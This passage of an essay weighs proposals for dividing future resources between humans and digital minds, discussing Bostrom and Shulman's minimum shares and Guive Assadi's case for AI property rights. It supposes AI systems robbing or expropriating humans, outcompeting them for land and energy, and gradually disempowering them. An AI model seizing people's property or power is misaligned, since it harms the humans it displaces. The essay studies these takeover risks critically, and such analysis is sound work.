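Policy C does not say how humans should divide their ten-thousandth. If they divided it as they divide wealth now, many would get almost nothing. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels. They think the case for each is plausible, but weaker than the case for the one before. First, everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. Second, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, perhaps 10 per cent, distributed broadly.

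The proposals differ greatly in size. For eight billion people with equal shares, they come to:

| Proposal | Humanity's share | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 1 quadrillionth |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 12.5 quadrillionths |
| 10 per cent for humanity | 10% | 12,500 quadrillionths |

A total utilitarian would count giving humanity 10 per cent as a thousand times as great a loss as policy C, and someone who thinks human well-being levels off as wealth grows would expect the extra to do people little good. The case for the larger share has to rest on something else, such as humans' ability to protect themselves or their having been here first, which is an arbitrary advantage like being born in a rich country.

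None of these minimums requires equality. Bostrom and Shulman say that fairness is compatible with sizable returns for developers and investors, so some people could own far more than the minimum. They also find it very plausible that past generations should receive some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, because carrying out people's wishes might benefit them even after death. They do not mention victims of injustice, but people who died in slavery would have a strong claim on that share, and honouring the claim would not require anyone to identify their heirs.

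### Resources that nobody owns yet

Most of the resources in these calculations are in outer space, so present owners do not hold them. If everything humans own today amounts to less than a ten-thousandth of the eventual total, digital minds could receive 99.99 per cent of that total without anyone losing what they now own.

Security of expectations gives present owners little claim to resources that nobody owns yet. *on owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises commentators who expect shares in OpenAI to be tradable for moons and galaxies. A shareholder who believed this might be disappointed to receive no galaxy, but would not have lost anything they owned. Bentham's concern about alarm does not support the shareholder's claim either, because a law assigning unclaimed galaxies to digital minds would not threaten anybody's home.

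Who gets these resources will still affect how secure people are on earth. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could soon dwarf those without it and leave them powerless in a conflict. They want governments to add to the Outer Space Treaty to reduce the risk of a race. Property rights in space may also be hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, those in neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years.

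Some people expect generosity to provide the minimum, but this would not be security in Bentham's sense, because people cannot plan around a gift that the donor may never make. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. It jokes that if a few people came to own whole galaxies, the worst outcome for anyone else would be owning a moon in one of his. A small fraction of such a fortune could indeed make everybody rich, if the donor kept the pledge.

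### Upheavals at digital speed

Even a generous minimum is worth little if it lasts only a few months. Bostrom and Shulman point out that wars, revolutions and expropriations might continue at their historical rate, measured in digital rather than human time. A human lifetime would then contain an implausibly large number of them.

Suppose a country has suffered one great expropriation every 200 years, and that digital minds make events happen 1,000 times faster. There would then be one every 73 days, or 400 in a life of 80 years. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of keeping their property each time would have only about a 2 per cent chance of keeping it through all 400.

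Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security will require extremely stable peace and economic protections. They suggest that AI could help provide these through "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement build to enforce it. The same technology could make an unjust distribution permanent, and they warn against making too many irreversible choices early. If the protections covered only a minimum level of wealth, courts and legislators could continue to correct holdings above it.

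### Assadi's argument from fear of being next

Treaty bots may not be necessary if AI systems have their own reasons to respect human property. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that they would if they owned property too. If a group of AI systems robbed humans, it would show that owners can lose everything once others become strong enough to take it. Each system would then have to worry about being robbed next, and systems outside the group would work and invest less.

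Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner would feel less secure. He cites Soviet Russia's policy of War Communism in 1918–21 as evidence of what happens when owners lose that security. The government nationalised industry and requisitioned crops, and industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the policy's effect.

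This is Bentham's argument about alarm, except that the alarmed owners are AI systems. It differs from Salib and Goldstein's case for AI property rights, which assumes that humans and AI systems could both gain from trade. Assadi thinks AI systems would leave humans alone even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely on rents and dividends.

A simple model shows when this would work. Let h be the human share of all wealth, and p the chance that robbing humans would eventually cost the AI systems everything as well. If they leave humans alone, they keep 1 − h of the total. If they rob them, they can expect 1 − p. They therefore do better to respect human property if:

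p > h

If humans own 0.01 per cent of everything, a 1-in-5,000 chance of having their own property seized next is enough to deter the AI systems from taking the human share, but the chance has to be more than 1 in 10 if humans own 10 per cent. A small human share may therefore be easier to protect than a large one, which counts in favour of policy C.

### Would AI systems really fear being next?

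Daniel Filan challenged this argument in a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He doubted that AI systems would see themselves in the humans' position. If humans produced nothing, AI systems could rob them and stop there, because everyone else would still be useful. In the model, p would then be close to zero.

Assadi answered that today's useful AI systems will become obsolete when better ones arrive, so they would be unwise to establish a rule that the strong may rob the useless. Filan accepted that this was plausible while AI continues to improve, but pointed out that progress might eventually end, and the best systems would then not have to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi thought they might still refrain from robbing others, because weaker systems that they employed could go on strike.

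Filan also asked why humans take what they want from animals. Assadi replied that ants cannot understand an offer of payment, whereas humans can trade with AI systems. He added that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man may not understand how Amazon works. But police and courts that Amazon does not control protect the ice-cream seller, and humans might have no such protection if AI systems ran the courts.

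A single seizure of property could start a collapse. Filan imagined that each AI system had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, and that others would see less reason to hold back once one had done so. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would seize property is about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but suggested that AI systems might police each other.

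History provides harder evidence, and some of it counts against Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as wrong, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and costly wars followed.

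He may be right about the wars, but the case still damages his argument. The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had adopted many American institutions, but they were expelled anyway. White Americans kept trusting their own titles afterward and evidently did not think they would be next. *on owning galaxies* predicts that AI systems could behave similarly, by respecting each other's property under rules that leave humans out.

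Assadi regards the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century as the clearest case of total expropriation serving the conquerors' interests. He attributes this to an enormous technological gap and the absence of any shared system of property. He therefore wants AI systems to join the human system early, while they still need humans. He concedes that his proposal would offer little protection if one AI system suddenly surpassed everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

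Even if he is right, individual owners would not be safe. He told AXRP that he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose their property in them. He also thought Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Under a similar plan, AI systems could pressure humans into selling nine-tenths of their land without destroying confidence in property.

### Losing ground without theft

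AI systems could also come to own nearly everything without taking anything from anyone. Assadi expects them to earn higher wages than humans and invest the money. Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while AI systems' wealth grows by 10 per cent. The human share falls to about 49 per cent after 100 years and below 1 per cent after 200. Nobody has lost a holding, and human wealth has grown about 17,000-fold. Protecting present holdings therefore does not protect the human share. To maintain that share, governments would have to tax AI systems or limit what they own, which would weaken the property rights that Assadi relies on. *dos capital* predicts that AI systems able to own capital would end up controlling all of it.

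A smaller share of wealth need not make humans worse off, but they might have to compete for necessities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that AI systems could outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials. A pensioner with £30,000 a year in dividends might spend £10,000 of it on food and heating. If AI systems' demand for land and electricity raised those prices fivefold, the same food and heating would cost her £50,000, even though she still owned all her shares. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) similarly doubts that humans would by default live comfortably as owners in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. Guaranteeing the pensioner a supply of food, housing and energy would protect her better than guaranteeing her shares.

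### Stability protects bad titles too

Assadi's argument gives AI systems a reason not to rob humans that doesn't depend on whether humans deserve what they own. If AI systems seized Martin's dam, other owners would be alarmed whether his great-grandfather had bought the valley or stolen it from the Lowes. The argument would apply just as well if one person owned all human wealth.

However, a human government that used the argument to refuse to compensate the Lowes would be misusing it. Owners who see a court apply a known rule about stolen land have little reason to fear for land they bought honestly. Assadi's own proposal would end a valuable form of property, since companies could no longer own the AI systems that gained rights. He compares this to the abolition of slavery, after which former slave owners kept their other possessions. If owners can remain secure through a change that large,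 they can also do so through a wealth tax that a legislature announces in advance.

*on owning galaxies* adds that an AI system that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took power. One commenter replied that developers are more likely to build systems that follow instructions and obey the law, and that rich people and officials would want to keep the existing order. That prediction about who would have influence is plausible, but it does not show that the existing order is fair.

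Correcting old wrongs may also become harder once AI systems hold property. If an AI system bought Martin's dam at the market price, it would have the same defence against the Lowes as the Coles have against the Reeds. It might still be relying on the dam centuries later, because it would not have to die.
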